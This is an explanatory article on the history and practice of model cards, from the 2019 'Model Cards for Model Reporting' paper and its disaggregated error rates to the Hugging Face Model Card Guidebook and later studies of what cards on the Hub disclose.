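# Model cards, the Hugging Face Model Card Guidebook and the people who created them

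## The 2019 paper that proposed model cards

A model card is a short document that developers publish with a trained machine-learning model. It states what the model is for, how the developers tested it, how well it worked for different groups of people, and where it fails. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) and presented it in January 2019 at a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in Atlanta. Developers now attach model cards to models on the Hugging Face Hub, a website for publishing and downloading models. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI publish similar but much longer documents, usually called "system cards".

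A machine-learning model is a mathematical procedure for making predictions, with settings that a computer works out from examples. Timnit Gebru, one of the paper's authors, explains the process with cat photos in the Ford Foundation's *Making AI systems more just with Hilary Pennington and Dr. Timnit Gebru*. Developers gather many pictures with and without cats, people label each one, and a model trained on those pictures can then label new ones. A model that sorts things into categories is called a classifier. Many classifiers produce a score, say between 0 and 1, and the user picks a threshold above which the score counts as a yes. After training, the developers can give the model to people who know nothing about the pictures used to train it.

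### Errors that surfaced too late

Mitchell and colleagues objected that hospitals, employers, schools and police forces were using trained models that came with little or no documentation of their performance, intended uses or pitfalls. Systematic errors came to light only after a model was in use and people affected by them complained. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, who found that commercial face recognition systems could not detect her face.

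In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial classifiers that guess a person's gender from a photo, using a new set of faces they had balanced by gender and skin type. Error rates were as high as 34.7% for darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Two existing test collections for facial analysis consisted of 79.6% and 86.2% lighter-skinned people, so a good average on either was weak evidence that a classifier worked well for darker-skinned people.

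Nine people wrote the model card paper. Eight worked at Google: Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru, Parker Barnes, Ben Hutchinson, Elena Spitzer, Lucy Vasserman, Simone Wu and Andrew Zaldivar. The ninth, Inioluwa Deborah Raji, was at the University of Toronto. Mitchell founded Google's Ethical AI team in 2017, according to *From Boggle to Google* (Jana, 2020), a company profile in which she compares a model card to the nutrition label on a food package. Gebru led the team with her. Gebru says that Google later fired her over a paper on the dangers of large language models. Mitchell later worked on model cards at Hugging Face.

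Hugging Face's *The Landscape of ML Documentation Tools* credits two earlier proposals for documenting datasets as the inspiration for model cards. *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) proposed a standard description of language data to expose cases where developers build technology with text from one population and apply it to another. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed giving every dataset the equivalent of an electronic component's datasheet. A capacitor's datasheet lists its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses, because small departures from the ideal component can matter a great deal in one circuit and hardly at all in another.

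Gebru and colleagues also drew a parallel with clinical trials, where a lack of diversity among participants had produced drugs that were more dangerous and less effective for some groups. Mitchell and colleagues repeated the comparison and added one with car crashes. Engineers introduced crash-test dummies with typical female characteristics only after researchers had found that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries in side impacts. Drugs tested only on men had led to overdoses in women, and in 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration required companies to break down trial results by age, race and gender. Mitchell and colleagues wanted the same for models. They called it disaggregated evaluation, which means reporting test results separately for each group or condition rather than only as one average.

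### The nine sections of a card

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" proposes cards of one or two pages, with nine sections that developers could adapt to the model. It includes completed cards for two sample models. One is a smile detector, which classifies the person in a photo as smiling or not smiling.

| Section | What the developers provide | What the authors wrote for the smile detector |
|---|---|---|
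| Model details | Developer, date, version, type of model, license, contact | Google and University of Toronto researchers, 2018, version 1; a convolutional neural network (a common design for images) |
| Intended use | Main uses and users; uses out of scope | Cartoon smiles, details for blind people, finding smiling photos; unsuitable for judging emotion |
| Factors | Groups, instruments and surroundings that may change performance | Gender and age tested; race, skin type, camera, lighting and humidity relevant but untested |
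| Metrics | Measures, decision thresholds, method of estimating uncertainty | Four error rates at a threshold of 0.5, with 95% confidence intervals |
| Evaluation data | Test datasets, reasons for choosing them, preparation | Test portion of CelebA, a public set of celebrity photos |
| Training data | The same details, where the developers can disclose them | Training portion of CelebA |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor and for combinations of factors | Error rates by gender, by age and by both together |
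| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms, mitigations, fraught uses | Faces of public figures; no new inferences about them |
| Caveats and recommendations | Missing groups, further tests, the ideal test data | No data on race or skin type; only two genders |

In the "Factors" section of a model card, developers list everything that could plausibly affect the model's performance and everything they tested, then explain any differences between the two lists. For example, skin type matters for face detection, but a developer may have no test photos labeled by skin type. Under "Evaluation data", the authors asked for public datasets, so that outsiders could repeat the tests, and for difficult cases as well as typical ones. For a model built for a workplace whose staff are all much alike, they suggested a second test on people from outside the workplace, such as children and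 the elderly.

For sorting people into groups, the authors preferred labels that those people had chosen for themselves or, failing that, labels clearly marked as someone else's perception. They admitted that it is not always clear whether a dataset should have race or gender labels at all.

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" proposed cards for many kinds of readers. Engineers could use a card to choose between models, policymakers could learn how a system might fail people, and someone affected by a model's decision could use the card to seek a remedy.

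### Four error rates

A yes/no classifier can be wrong in two ways. It can answer yes when the truth is no (a false positive) or no when the truth is yes (a false negative). Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to report four rates, because the same mistakes look different depending on what one divides them by:

- The false positive rate is the share of true no cases that the model marks yes.
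- The false negative rate is the share of true yes cases that the model marks no.
- The false discovery rate is the share of the model's yes answers that are wrong.
- The false omission rate is the share of the model's no answers that are wrong.

Which rate matters most depends on a person's relation to the system. In the authors' example, the people running a surveillance system may care most about a low false negative rate, to avoid missing anyone, while the people under surveillance want a low false positive rate. The rates also correspond to formal definitions of fairness. A model satisfies "equality of opportunity" if its false negative rates are equal across groups, and "equality of odds" if its false positive rates are equal too. The authors therefore recommended publishing all four rates, with a note on which ones the developers had prioritized and why.

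To see what an average can hide, suppose a developer tests a smile detector on 1,000 photos, 900 of people in Group A and 100 of people in Group B.

| Invented figures | Group A | Group B | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 430 | 30 | 460 |
| False positives | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| False negatives | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| True negatives | 430 | 55 | 485 |
| Accuracy | 95.6% | 85.0% | 94.5% |
| False positive rate | 4.4% | 15.4% | 5.8% |
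| False negative rate | 4.4% | 14.3% | 5.2% |
| False discovery rate | 4.4% | 25.0% | 6.1% |
| False omission rate | 4.4% | 8.3% | 4.9% |

A developer who published only the pooled column would report 94.5% accuracy and a false discovery rate of 6.1%. Both figures are correct, but when the detector marks someone as smiling, it is wrong 25% of the time for Group B (10 of 40) and 4.4% of the time for Group A (20 of 450). Group B makes up only a tenth of the photos, so its errors have little effect on the pooled figures.

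Part of that gap comes from how many people are smiling in each group, rather than from the quality of the detector. Half the people in Group A are smiling, but only 35% of those in Group B. If the detector had Group A's false positive and false negative rates in both groups, Group B's false discovery rate would still be about 8%. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) make a more general version of this point in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*. When groups really do differ, for example in how common an illness is, even the best possible predictor will usually perform differently across them, so equal performance is an unreliable measure of fairness. They still call disaggregated evaluation critical, but they want evaluators to state their assumptions about how the groups came to differ and adjust the comparison accordingly.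 The original paper discusses this much less. It describes parity across groups as a common definition of fairness and largely leaves readers to work out what causes a disparity.

### Why the authors wanted combinations of groups

Mitchell and colleagues asked for results by characteristics such as gender and age, and for intersectional results, which cover combinations such as older men. They took the idea from the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw and from a lawsuit made famous by her 1989 paper, *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*. Emma DeGraffenreid and four other Black women sued General Motors, arguing that its seniority system carried forward past discrimination against Black women. The trial court would hear a claim of race discrimination or of sex discrimination, "but not a combination of both". It saw no past sex discrimination for the system to carry forward, since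 the company had hired women for years, although those women were white. The court also dismissed the race claim and recommended that the plaintiffs join another race case against the company. In Crenshaw's reading, this left Black women protected only where their experience matched that of white women or Black men.

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" wrongly says that Black women like DeGraffenreid had no chance of a job at General Motors. According to the Eighth Circuit's 1977 opinion on appeal, *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis*, the company hired DeGraffenreid in June 1973 and laid her off the following January. Its St. Louis plant had employed only one Black woman before 1970, a janitor, but hired 154 between 1970 and 1973. When a recession came, the company dismissed the most recent hires first, which removed every Black woman in production. The lesson for testing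 still holds, because separate checks on women and on Black workers can both look acceptable while Black women fare far worse.

Combinations of attributes create a statistical problem that Crenshaw had already found in the courts. In another of her cases, *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters*, the judges let a Black woman use only figures on Black women, and there were too few of them to prove anything. Model testers face the same problem because, as *meval* (2025), a paper on a statistical toolbox for this kind of testing, explains, the number of subgroups multiplies with every attribute and some become very small. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) treats covering every intersection as infeasible, including for current models, which evaluators often compare across languages and accents. Mitchell and colleagues responded by requiring confidence intervals, ranges that show how far chance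 could have moved a result. In the invented example, Group B's false discovery rate of 25% rests on 40 yes answers, and its 95% interval runs from roughly 14% to 40%. Group A's runs from about 3% to 7%. The gap is real, but its size is quite uncertain, and splitting Group B by age would increase the uncertainty.

### The two sample cards

For the smile detector, the authors calculated their intervals by bootstrap resampling, which meant redrawing the test set at random many times and measuring how much each error rate varied. The false discovery rate was much higher for older men than for other groups, meaning that many of the older men the detector marked as smiling were not. For men as a whole, the most noticeable problem was a high false negative rate, or smiles the detector missed. Someone who looked only at the results by gender would therefore have worried about the wrong error for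 older men.

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* concluded that the detector might not suit a diverse audience, that it was better for tasks like picking out "fun moments" from an album, and that further training on photos of older men might help. The demonstration is modest, since it used CelebA as a proof of concept, other people had judged the celebrities' age and gender by eye, and the dataset had no labels for skin type, the characteristic on which *Gender Shades* had found large differences.

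Their other sample was Perspective API, a product in real use. This service from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, scores how likely readers are to find a comment "toxic", which roughly means rude or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion. Jigsaw's staff had found that the model did well on their test data, and had checked the human labels behind it. But *Pinpointing the Bias*, a lesson in a Google course, recounts that users discovered the model gave high scores to harmless comments that mentioned certain identities.

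In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017), Dixon, Li and colleagues had traced the bias in a similar model to its training data. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic training comments but only 0.5% of comments overall, so the model learned to treat the word as a sign of toxicity and gave "I am a gay man" a high score. Adding 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles to the 127,820 training comments reduced the bias without hurting overall accuracy. To measure the bias, they put identity terms into template sentences, half toxic and half harmless, which gave 77,000 test comments. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* used an intersectional version of this test set.

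The toxicity card reports pinned AUC, a measure also from Dixon and colleagues. Ordinary AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect model scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. AUC can miss bias when it is calculated within a single group. If a model raises the toxicity score of every comment containing the word "gay" by the same amount, the toxic ones still outrank the harmless ones. Pinned AUC mixes the group's comments half and half with comments from the whole dataset, so a harmless comment about gay people is also compared with toxic comments about everyone else.

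The card shows results for versions 1 and 5 of the scorer. Version 1 did poorly on several terms, especially "gay", "lesbian" and "homosexual", and version 5 was much more even. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias*, give figures for versions 1 and 6 on the original template set, where pinned AUC rose from 0.87 to 0.96 for "gay" and from 0.91 to 0.99 for "lesbian". They also found that deleting half of the harmless test comments containing "gay" raised version 1's result for the word from 0.87 to 0.91, although the model was the same. The measure is reliable only when every group has the same mix of toxic and harmless comments. The template set on the sample card meets that condition, but real comments rarely do. Vasserman was an author of both papers, and the warning about the sample card's metric came within about two months of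 the conference.

Mitchell and colleagues concluded from the difference between the two versions that developers should update the card with every release. Jigsaw published model cards for Perspective, but Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found that it retrained the model silently, with no changelog and no way for researchers to stay on a fixed version. They cite a test in which other researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version of the service, and the number of prompts labeled toxic fell by 49%. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service closes after December 31, 2026, so researchers will no longer be able to repeat such checks.

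### What the authors conceded

The section on training data is the weakest of the nine. Mitchell and colleagues wanted as much detail there as for the test data, but accepted that the data might be proprietary or covered by a non-disclosure agreement. In that case they asked for a minimum, such as how the various groups are distributed in the data. They also told companies that they did not have to reveal private training techniques in the "Model details" section. The toxicity card already uses the exception for training data. It describes the data as proprietary and gives only an outline, comments from forums such as Wikipedia and the *New York Times* with labels from crowdworkers. An outsider could learn from the card that version 1 mishandled the word "gay", but would have had trouble working out why.

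The larger concession is that a card's usefulness and accuracy depend on the integrity of whoever writes it, because the developers choose the groups, the metrics and the test data, and write the card themselves. The authors thought it unlikely that anyone could soon standardize the format tightly enough to prevent misleading results, deliberate or otherwise. I think they were right to worry about this, and nothing in the nine sections addresses it.

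Developers are not obliged to report the group for which their model does worst, so Mitchell and colleagues also wanted third-party audits, adversarial testing by people who try to make the model fail, and better ways for users to report problems. User reports had revealed Perspective's trouble with the word "gay".

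## The Hugging Face Model Card Guidebook of 2022

Gebru said Google fired her in December 2020, but Google said it had accepted her resignation. Google fired Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company. Mitchell said she had been raising concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's firing. Hugging Face hired Mitchell that August.

### Model cards on the Hub before Mitchell arrived

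The Hub already had model cards by then. The July 2020 revision of *Transformers* (Wolf, Debut and colleagues, 2019), which describes Hugging Face's main software library, counts 2,097 user-uploaded models. Each upload automatically got a web page, and the uploader could add a model card with details of the training, the datasets and any known biases. Wolf and colleagues credit the idea to the model card paper. By September 2020 users were swapping advice on the company's forum, where stas (2020) wrote in *Tips for Debugging Model Cards* that two pages of documentation had not solved the problem.

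In December 2020 Hugging Face moved all the cards into the models' own repositories, the folders that hold each model's files. In its forum notice, *About the Model cards category*, Hugging Face told people who wanted to correct someone else's card to post a message and tag the author, because the site did not yet let them propose edits. By April 2022, according to *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022), the Hub displayed every model's README file, the text file that customarily introduces a repository, under the label "Model Card", so anything an uploader wrote in that file became a model card.

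The Hub already had model cards when Mitchell joined Hugging Face. She told Muller in *Machine Learning Experts* that her early work on fairness at Google wasn't getting much uptake, and that Gebru's idea for datasheets suggested a remedy. Engineers care about launches, so they might do the work if it produced a document that counted as a launch. But the people who had to fill in the cards still didn't want to "sit around thinking about documentation and ethics", so Mitchell joined Hugging Face partly to standardize the process and automate as much of it as possible.

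### The authors and the five parts

Mitchell wrote the Guidebook with Ezi Ozoani and Marissa Gerchick. At Hugging Face, Ozoani led work on ethics and red-teaming, which means trying to make a model misbehave (AI Council, *Ezi Ozoani*). She later co-founded Aethon, which builds AI systems for finance. She also co-wrote *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), a study of 32,000 model cards. Gerchick is a data scientist who has worked for a US Senate antitrust subcommittee (Berkman Klein Center, *Marissa Gerchick*). She now manages data science work at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, *Marissa Gerchick*).

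Hugging Face's *Model Card Guidebook* introduced or updated five things:

- a blank template for a model card
- an annotated copy of the template, with instructions for each field
- a card creator tool, a web form for people who don't program
- a user study of what people want from model cards
- a landscape analysis, or survey of other ways to document machine learning.

The landscape analysis sorts 16 documentation tools by whether they document data, models and methods, or whole systems. It includes "method cards", whose inventors thought model cards gave engineers too little guidance on how to build a model. They compared a model card to the nutritional information for a cooked meal and a method card to the recipe.

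The team studied published model cards to design the template. The Hub had 101,041 models at the time, but the 200 most popular accounted for most downloads. The team listed the headings that recurred in popular language models' cards, grouped similar ones, and used the card for BLOOM as a guide. BLOOM is a large language model from BigScience, a research collaboration whose meetings Mitchell had attended, as she told Tech Brew's *AI ethics pioneer Margaret Mitchell on her five year plan* (2021). Drawing on existing cards gave the template a format that developers would recognize, but also biased it toward language models and toward what popular cards already disclosed.

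### The template, section by section

The table follows the current version of Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template* and compares it with the nine sections of 2019.

| Template section | What the author provides | Change from 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Model Details | Developers, funders, type, language, license, base model, links | Adds funders and the base model; has no field for the date |
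| Uses | Direct use, downstream use, out-of-scope use | Adds downstream use, such as use inside a larger product |
| Bias, Risks, and Limitations | Foreseeable problems and recommendations | Merges "Ethical considerations" with "Caveats and recommendations" |
| Training Details | Data, preparation, speed, size and duration | Adds the training procedure to "Training data" |
| Evaluation | Test data, factors, metrics, results, and an optional assessment of societal impact | Merges "Factors", "Metrics", "Evaluation data" and "Quantitative analyses" |
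| Model Examination (optional) | Work on explaining the model's behavior | New section |
| Environmental Impact | Hardware, hours of use, computing region, carbon emitted | New |
| Technical Specifications (optional) | Architecture, training objective, hardware, software | Expands an item in "Model details" |
| Citation, Glossary, More Information (all optional) | Reference, definitions, further reading | Moves the citation; the rest is new |
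| Model Card Authors (optional) and Contact | Who wrote the card and who answers questions | Adds credit for the card's authors |
| How to Get Started | Sample code | New |

The new field for a base model suits the Hub, where developers often further train someone else's model. A reader can follow the link to the original model's card, which may describe flaws that the new model has inherited.

The "Evaluation" section lost the most detail. The new template has a single field in place of the two lists of factors that Mitchell and colleagues wanted. It recommends disaggregated evaluation, but has no prompt for intersectional results, decision thresholds or estimates of uncertainty. Some of these omissions make sense for language models, since thresholds matter little when a model generates text. For classifiers, the omissions are a loss, since the smile detector's trouble with older men showed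 up only in the intersectional results. According to the instructions, most authors use the section to report overall benchmark scores.

The annotated template defines the terms in "Bias, Risks, and Limitations" more carefully. A bias is a stereotype, or uneven performance for some group of people. A risk is a social problem that the model might cause, and a limitation is a likely technical failure that users can do something about.

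The instructions also divide the work among three roles. The developer, who writes the code and runs the training, fills in the training procedure and technical specifications, supplies the test results, and helps with limitations. The "sociotechnic", someone such as a lawyer, ethicist or sociologist who can analyze how technology and society interact, writes about bias and risks and helps identify out-of-scope uses. The project organizer fills in "Model Details" and "Uses", and may also handle the training data, the citation and the contact details. No role covers the environmental impact section. One person may hold several roles, and someone who uploads a model alone has to fill all three, including the sociotechnic's.

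### How a card works on the Hub

A model card on the Hub is a plain text file called README.md. It has two parts, as Hugging Face's *Model Cards* explains: a header of labeled facts for the website's software, and below it the text for people. Hugging Face's *Building a model card* gives the header for CamemBERT, a French language model:

```
language: fr
license: mit
datasets:
- oscar
```

The Hub uses these header lines to list CamemBERT as a French model, available under the MIT license and trained on a dataset called Oscar, so someone who filters the Hub for French models will find it. Other header fields record the model's task, its base model, a newer version or its test scores, and the Hub displays the scores on the model's page. Many software libraries fill in part of the header when a developer uploads a model. Hugging Face's *Full-text search* also covers the text below the header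 in all model cards.

A model without a header is harder to find, so developers have a practical reason to write at least that part of the card. They have little such incentive to write the section on bias and risks, because they can complete every header field that affects the filters without describing how the model fails.

Hugging Face does not require a model card. *Building a model card* recommends filling in as many sections as possible but leaves the choice to the uploader. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that about a third of the Hub's models had no card.

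### Eight people's views

Hugging Face's *User Studies* surveyed eight people: two machine-learning engineers, a lawyer for technology and regulatory affairs, a developer advocate, an executive assistant, a monetization lead, a policy manager who was also an AI researcher, and a research intern. Respondents said what they wanted to know about a model, commented on three card formats, and ranked a card's sections as readers and as writers.

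Three respondents wanted to know what task the model was for, two mentioned training data, and two wanted sample code. Asked what they disliked about model cards, one replied, "writing them lol bless you". The full answers, in Hugging Face's *Appendix*, also include complaints about empty cards, missing license information and the time it takes to write a good card.

The existing card for DistilGPT2, a small language model, was an ordinary page of text, and the respondents found it concise and readable. Most found an interactive card by Nazneen Rajani of Hugging Face overwhelming, though a few liked it a lot. Several also found a simpler, semi-interactive card by Ozoani overwhelming. This was awkward for Mitchell, who wanted readers to be able to move a decision threshold on a card and watch the error rates change. Rajani had also co-written *Interactive Model Cards* (2022), in which one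 expert complained that standard cards read like summaries of academic papers. As a compromise, the survey respondents suggested a plain card with extra interactive features for advanced readers.

"Bias, Risks, and Limitations" came second both in the order people would read a card and in the order they would write one. I wouldn't put much weight on that ranking, because it may largely reflect the questionnaire. Respondents mostly said they would write the sections in the order the questionnaire listed them, and their reading order was close to it. The result on difficulty is more convincing. Respondents broadly agreed that the sections on uses and on risks and limitations were the hardest to write, and the team identified "Bias, Risks, and Limitations" as the most challenging.

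### Default text for the hardest section

The team responded by writing part of that section for people creating model cards. They collected the passages on bias and limitations from cards across the Hub, most of which had no subsection on risks. They grouped the passages by type of model and looked for wording that recurred in the cards of heavily downloaded models. The card creator tool offers this text to anyone documenting a model of the same type, or a general version if the author doesn't name a type.

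An existing language model that is further trained on cooking recipes will probably keep its stereotypes, so a borrowed, general warning about them is more useful to readers than a blank space. Editing a draft is also easier than starting from nothing, especially for a developer who has never written a model card.

*User Studies* credits the prompts with increasing the number of model cards, but gives no figures and no comparison with developers who didn't use the tool. The number would probably have risen anyway as the Hub grew. The Hub had 101,041 models when the team was writing and 765,973 in July 2024, according to *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025).

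A card can now mislead readers by discussing bias when nobody has tested the model for it, because they can't tell whether a warning was copied from elsewhere or is based on test results. McMillan-Major, Osei and colleagues warned in *Reusable Templates and Guides For Documenting Datasets and Models* (2021) that some authors might describe a possible harm and then feel excused from addressing it. Their own template, for dataset cards on the Hub, filled blank sections with "More Information Needed", so readers could at least see what was missing.

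Authors often leave such placeholders unchanged. Rao and colleagues found that 52,983 of the 64,116 cards with a risk-related section had kept the template's default text. That figure covers unfilled templates in general and provides little evidence about the warnings the tool offers, but it suggests that many developers will leave whatever text is already there. If so, a borrowed warning is riskier than an obvious blank. The tool could have kept most of the benefit of suggested text by marking it as unverified until the author confirmed it.

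### One document for every reader

The Guidebook's larger aim was to make the model card a "boundary object", a single document that people with different backgrounds and goals can use. Its intended readers include developers, students, policymakers, ethicists and people affected by a model. The Guidebook acknowledged that this would be difficult.

In the survey, a respondent who described himself as non-technical valued the chance to understand the basics of a model, and the plain card worked reasonably well for a mixed group. But another respondent said that cards mix so much information for different audiences that it is hard to find what matters for a particular use. In a note beside that comment, the team suggested a switch between views for different audiences. That might help, although each group would be reading something close to its own document.

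None of the eight people surveyed took part as someone affected by a model's decisions, such as a rejected job applicant, although the 2019 paper expressed the hope that such people could use a card to seek a remedy. The survey also did not test whether a card helped anyone choose a better model or avoid a bad one.

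## What published model cards disclose and leave out

In October 2022, before Hugging Face released the Guidebook, fewer than half the models on the Hub had a card. Liang and colleagues, who included Ozoani of the Guidebook team, found cards for 32,111 of 74,970 models, or 42.8%, although the text of their paper also gives 44.2%. The models with cards accounted for 90.5% of all downloads.

### What the cards contained in 2022

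Liang and colleagues searched each card for keywords that mark the standard sections, such as mentions of CO2 for environmental impact.

| Section | Share of all 32,111 cards | Share of the top 100 cards by downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Most developers described how they had built a model, but few described how well it worked or where it failed. Liang and colleagues used software to sort the sentences in evaluation sections by topic, and found performance results in only 26.9% of those sections, or about 4% of all cards. The software probably missed some results, and some authors may have put their scores elsewhere. The reported results were mostly averages over a whole test set, so disaggregated evaluation, the main thing Mitchell and colleagues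 had asked for in 2019, was rare.

Developers rarely disclosed emissions unless software did it for them. Of the 639 cards with an environmental section, 542 had text from AutoNLP or AutoTrain, tools that build a model and write part of its card. Without those tools, the share of cards with such a section would have been about 0.3%.

The share of cards with a training section was rising by about 0.2% a week, and the share with an environmental section was also rising, but the shares with the other sections were falling. The number of models on the Hub was doubling every 22 weeks, so newcomers had written a large part of the cards at any given time.

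### Forty-two new cards

Liang and colleagues also tested whether a better card would increase a model's downloads. A co-author who worked at Hugging Face wrote cards for 42 models. These models ranked among the 5,000 most downloaded, dated from 2021 or 2022, and had either no card or one of at most 100 words. Each new card took about 40 minutes to write and was roughly 600 words long. The team uploaded 26 of them in the week of November 7, 2022, and the other 16 a week later. They left the cards of 92 similar models unchanged for comparison.

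They then compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and three weeks after. They divided each model's downloads by its earlier average so that a few very popular models would not dominate the results. The estimated effect of a card is the change among the models with new cards minus the change among the comparison models. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that raised or lowered downloads equally in both groups.

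In the first batch, downloads rose by 2.2% for models with new cards and 2.4% for those without. In the second batch, downloads rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval: 10.6% to 47.5%) for models with new cards, while the comparison models showed no significant change.

This is weak evidence that cards attract users. The larger batch showed no effect, so the positive result rests on 16 models. Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the first batch. But the holiday fell on November 24 that year, within three weeks after both uploads, so it should have dampened the second batch too. Ozoani and Rajani worked at Hugging Face, which had an interest in showing that its cards were useful, although the team declared no conflict of interest. They describe the results as preliminary and call for larger, randomized studies.

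Downloads are also a doubtful measure of a card's value. Many come from scripts that fetch a model automatically, without anyone reading the card. A card that describes a model's limitations frankly should sometimes reduce downloads, because some readers will learn from it that the model won't work for them.

### Later counts

By 2025, 67% of the Hub's 1.86 million models had a card, according to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*. The median length was 238 words, but a few very long cards, including one of about 2.8 million words, raised the mean to 436. When developers adapt an existing model, their cards tend to be shorter than the original's and to rely more on templates and automatically generated text, so some of the growth in cards comes from text that nobody wrote for the specific model.

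The cards are also hard to compare. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined 100 cards from the Hub and the documentation of five leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, and found 947 different section names. Information on how to use a model appeared under 97 of them, evaluation under 52, training under 38 and licenses under eight. More than 90% of the 100 Hub cards covered the model's architecture and its test metrics. About 60% mentioned bias and fairness, but often superficially.

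In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on January 11, 2026. Of these, 498 had a card and 425 named a license, but only 376 had any safety-specific fields and only 106 had an acceptable use policy, which lists what the developer forbids people to do with the model. They criticize many safety sections for giving general warnings, such as that the model "may generate harmful content", without describing any test or the conditions in which the model misbehaved. Such warnings don't help users much because they apply to nearly every language model.

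In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) read ten cards closely and compared them with 26 sets of AI ethics guidelines. All ten included some information about the quality of the data, training or results. But they contained little about fairness, explaining the model's decisions, or the factors that influence accuracy, which had their own section in the 2019 format. The sample is small, but half the cards came from a group that earlier researchers had praised and the rest from models then trending on the Hub, so ordinary cards are unlikely to be better.

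These figures do not form a trend because the studies examined different sets of cards and mostly looked for different things. For example, the figures of 17.4% for 2022 and 75% for 2026 do not show that safety disclosure rose, since Liang and colleagues looked for a limitations section in every card on the Hub, while Chae and colleagues looked for safety-related fields in the cards of the 500 most downloaded models. *AI Transparency Atlas* used a third kind of sample, made up of 100 cards.

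The share of Hub models with any card is the only figure that was measured twice in roughly the same way. It was 42.8% in the first count and 67% in the later one, but this increase doesn't show what the Guidebook achieved. The Hub grew about 25-fold between the two counts, and many cards in both contained automatically generated text. None of these studies compared developers who used the Guidebook's template with similar developers who didn't.

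### Popular models have longer cards

François, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* that competition improved model cards. Developers choosing between hundreds of similar models needed reliable information, they write, and providers who supplied it earned their trust.

Chae and colleagues counted the words related to safety and governance in each of the top 500 cards. A model's downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in these counts, and its developer mattered more. Cards from Meta and Google tended to contain many such words, while cards for Alibaba's Qwen models tended to contain few.

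Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) seem to contradict this in *Learning From the Best*. From 2.67 million models on the Hub in February 2026, they kept 66,909 that were at least six months old, reasonably large, and liked by at least two users. They compared the top 10% by downloads with the bottom 80%. The popular models' cards had a median of 451 words, against 234 for the others, and contained more code examples and more links to papers and software. Of the 31 features they examined, card length was the most useful for predicting popularity.

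Popular models tend to have longer cards, but the effect is small by the usual standards. A randomly chosen popular model has a longer card than a randomly chosen unpopular one about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Wu and colleagues also warn against reading this as causal. A well-staffed company can produce both a good model and a long card, and a developer whose model is already popular has more reason to improve its documentation.

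Both findings can be true. Chae and colleagues compared only models that were among the most downloaded on the Hub, so they could not have seen a difference between popular models and obscure ones. The two studies also measured different things. A card can double in length through added installation instructions and sample code without any description of how the model fails. Wu and colleagues checked whether developers had listed test results in the card's header, and found at most a negligible difference between popular and unpopular models. Competition may well encourage developers to write cards that make a model easy to use, but there is little evidence that it encourages them to be open about the model's errors.

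### Proposals to standardize the cards

Mamirov and colleagues propose that developers of all high-impact models fill in a core set of 20 to 30 fields, including the intended use, the exact names of the main benchmarks, the general types of training data and the known areas of risk. They would require developers to publish this information in a format that software can read, so that regulators and researchers could compare models automatically. They doubt that voluntary guidance would work, because developers have little incentive to follow it. They also reject creating an entirely new framework, because many already exist, and setting a worldwide standard immediately, because governments would struggle to agree on one and might weaken it.

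A shared core would solve the problem of the 97 headings but do less to improve the content. Making a field compulsory only ensures that developers put something in it, and many risk sections on the Hub still hold the template's default text. The scoring system that Mamirov and colleagues built has a similar weakness. It uses three language models to rate whether public documents cover a topic in detail, mention it or omit it, so a detailed but false statement would get full marks. It also gives fairness and bias evaluations, which Mitchell and colleagues most wanted, only 3 points out of 100, one fewer than a description of the model's architecture.

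The other objection is that disclosure burdens small developers. Perault, in *AI Model Facts*, argues that many proposed disclosure laws would overwhelm startups with compliance work and bring users minimal benefit. The article appears on the website of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in startups and so has an interest in the question. The cards in Liang and colleagues' experiment took 40 minutes each, which suggests that writing down what is already known takes little time. Testing a model on every relevant group of people takes much more work, and a small developer may have no suitable data. Limiting the core to high-impact models, as Mamirov and colleagues propose, would partly answer the objection but leave most cards on the Hub as they are.

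Puhlfürß and colleagues want model cards to cover more, and they list 43 ethical requirements as the basis for a revised card. The list could help developers who want to be thorough, but developers already leave much of the existing template blank and would probably leave more sections blank in a longer one.

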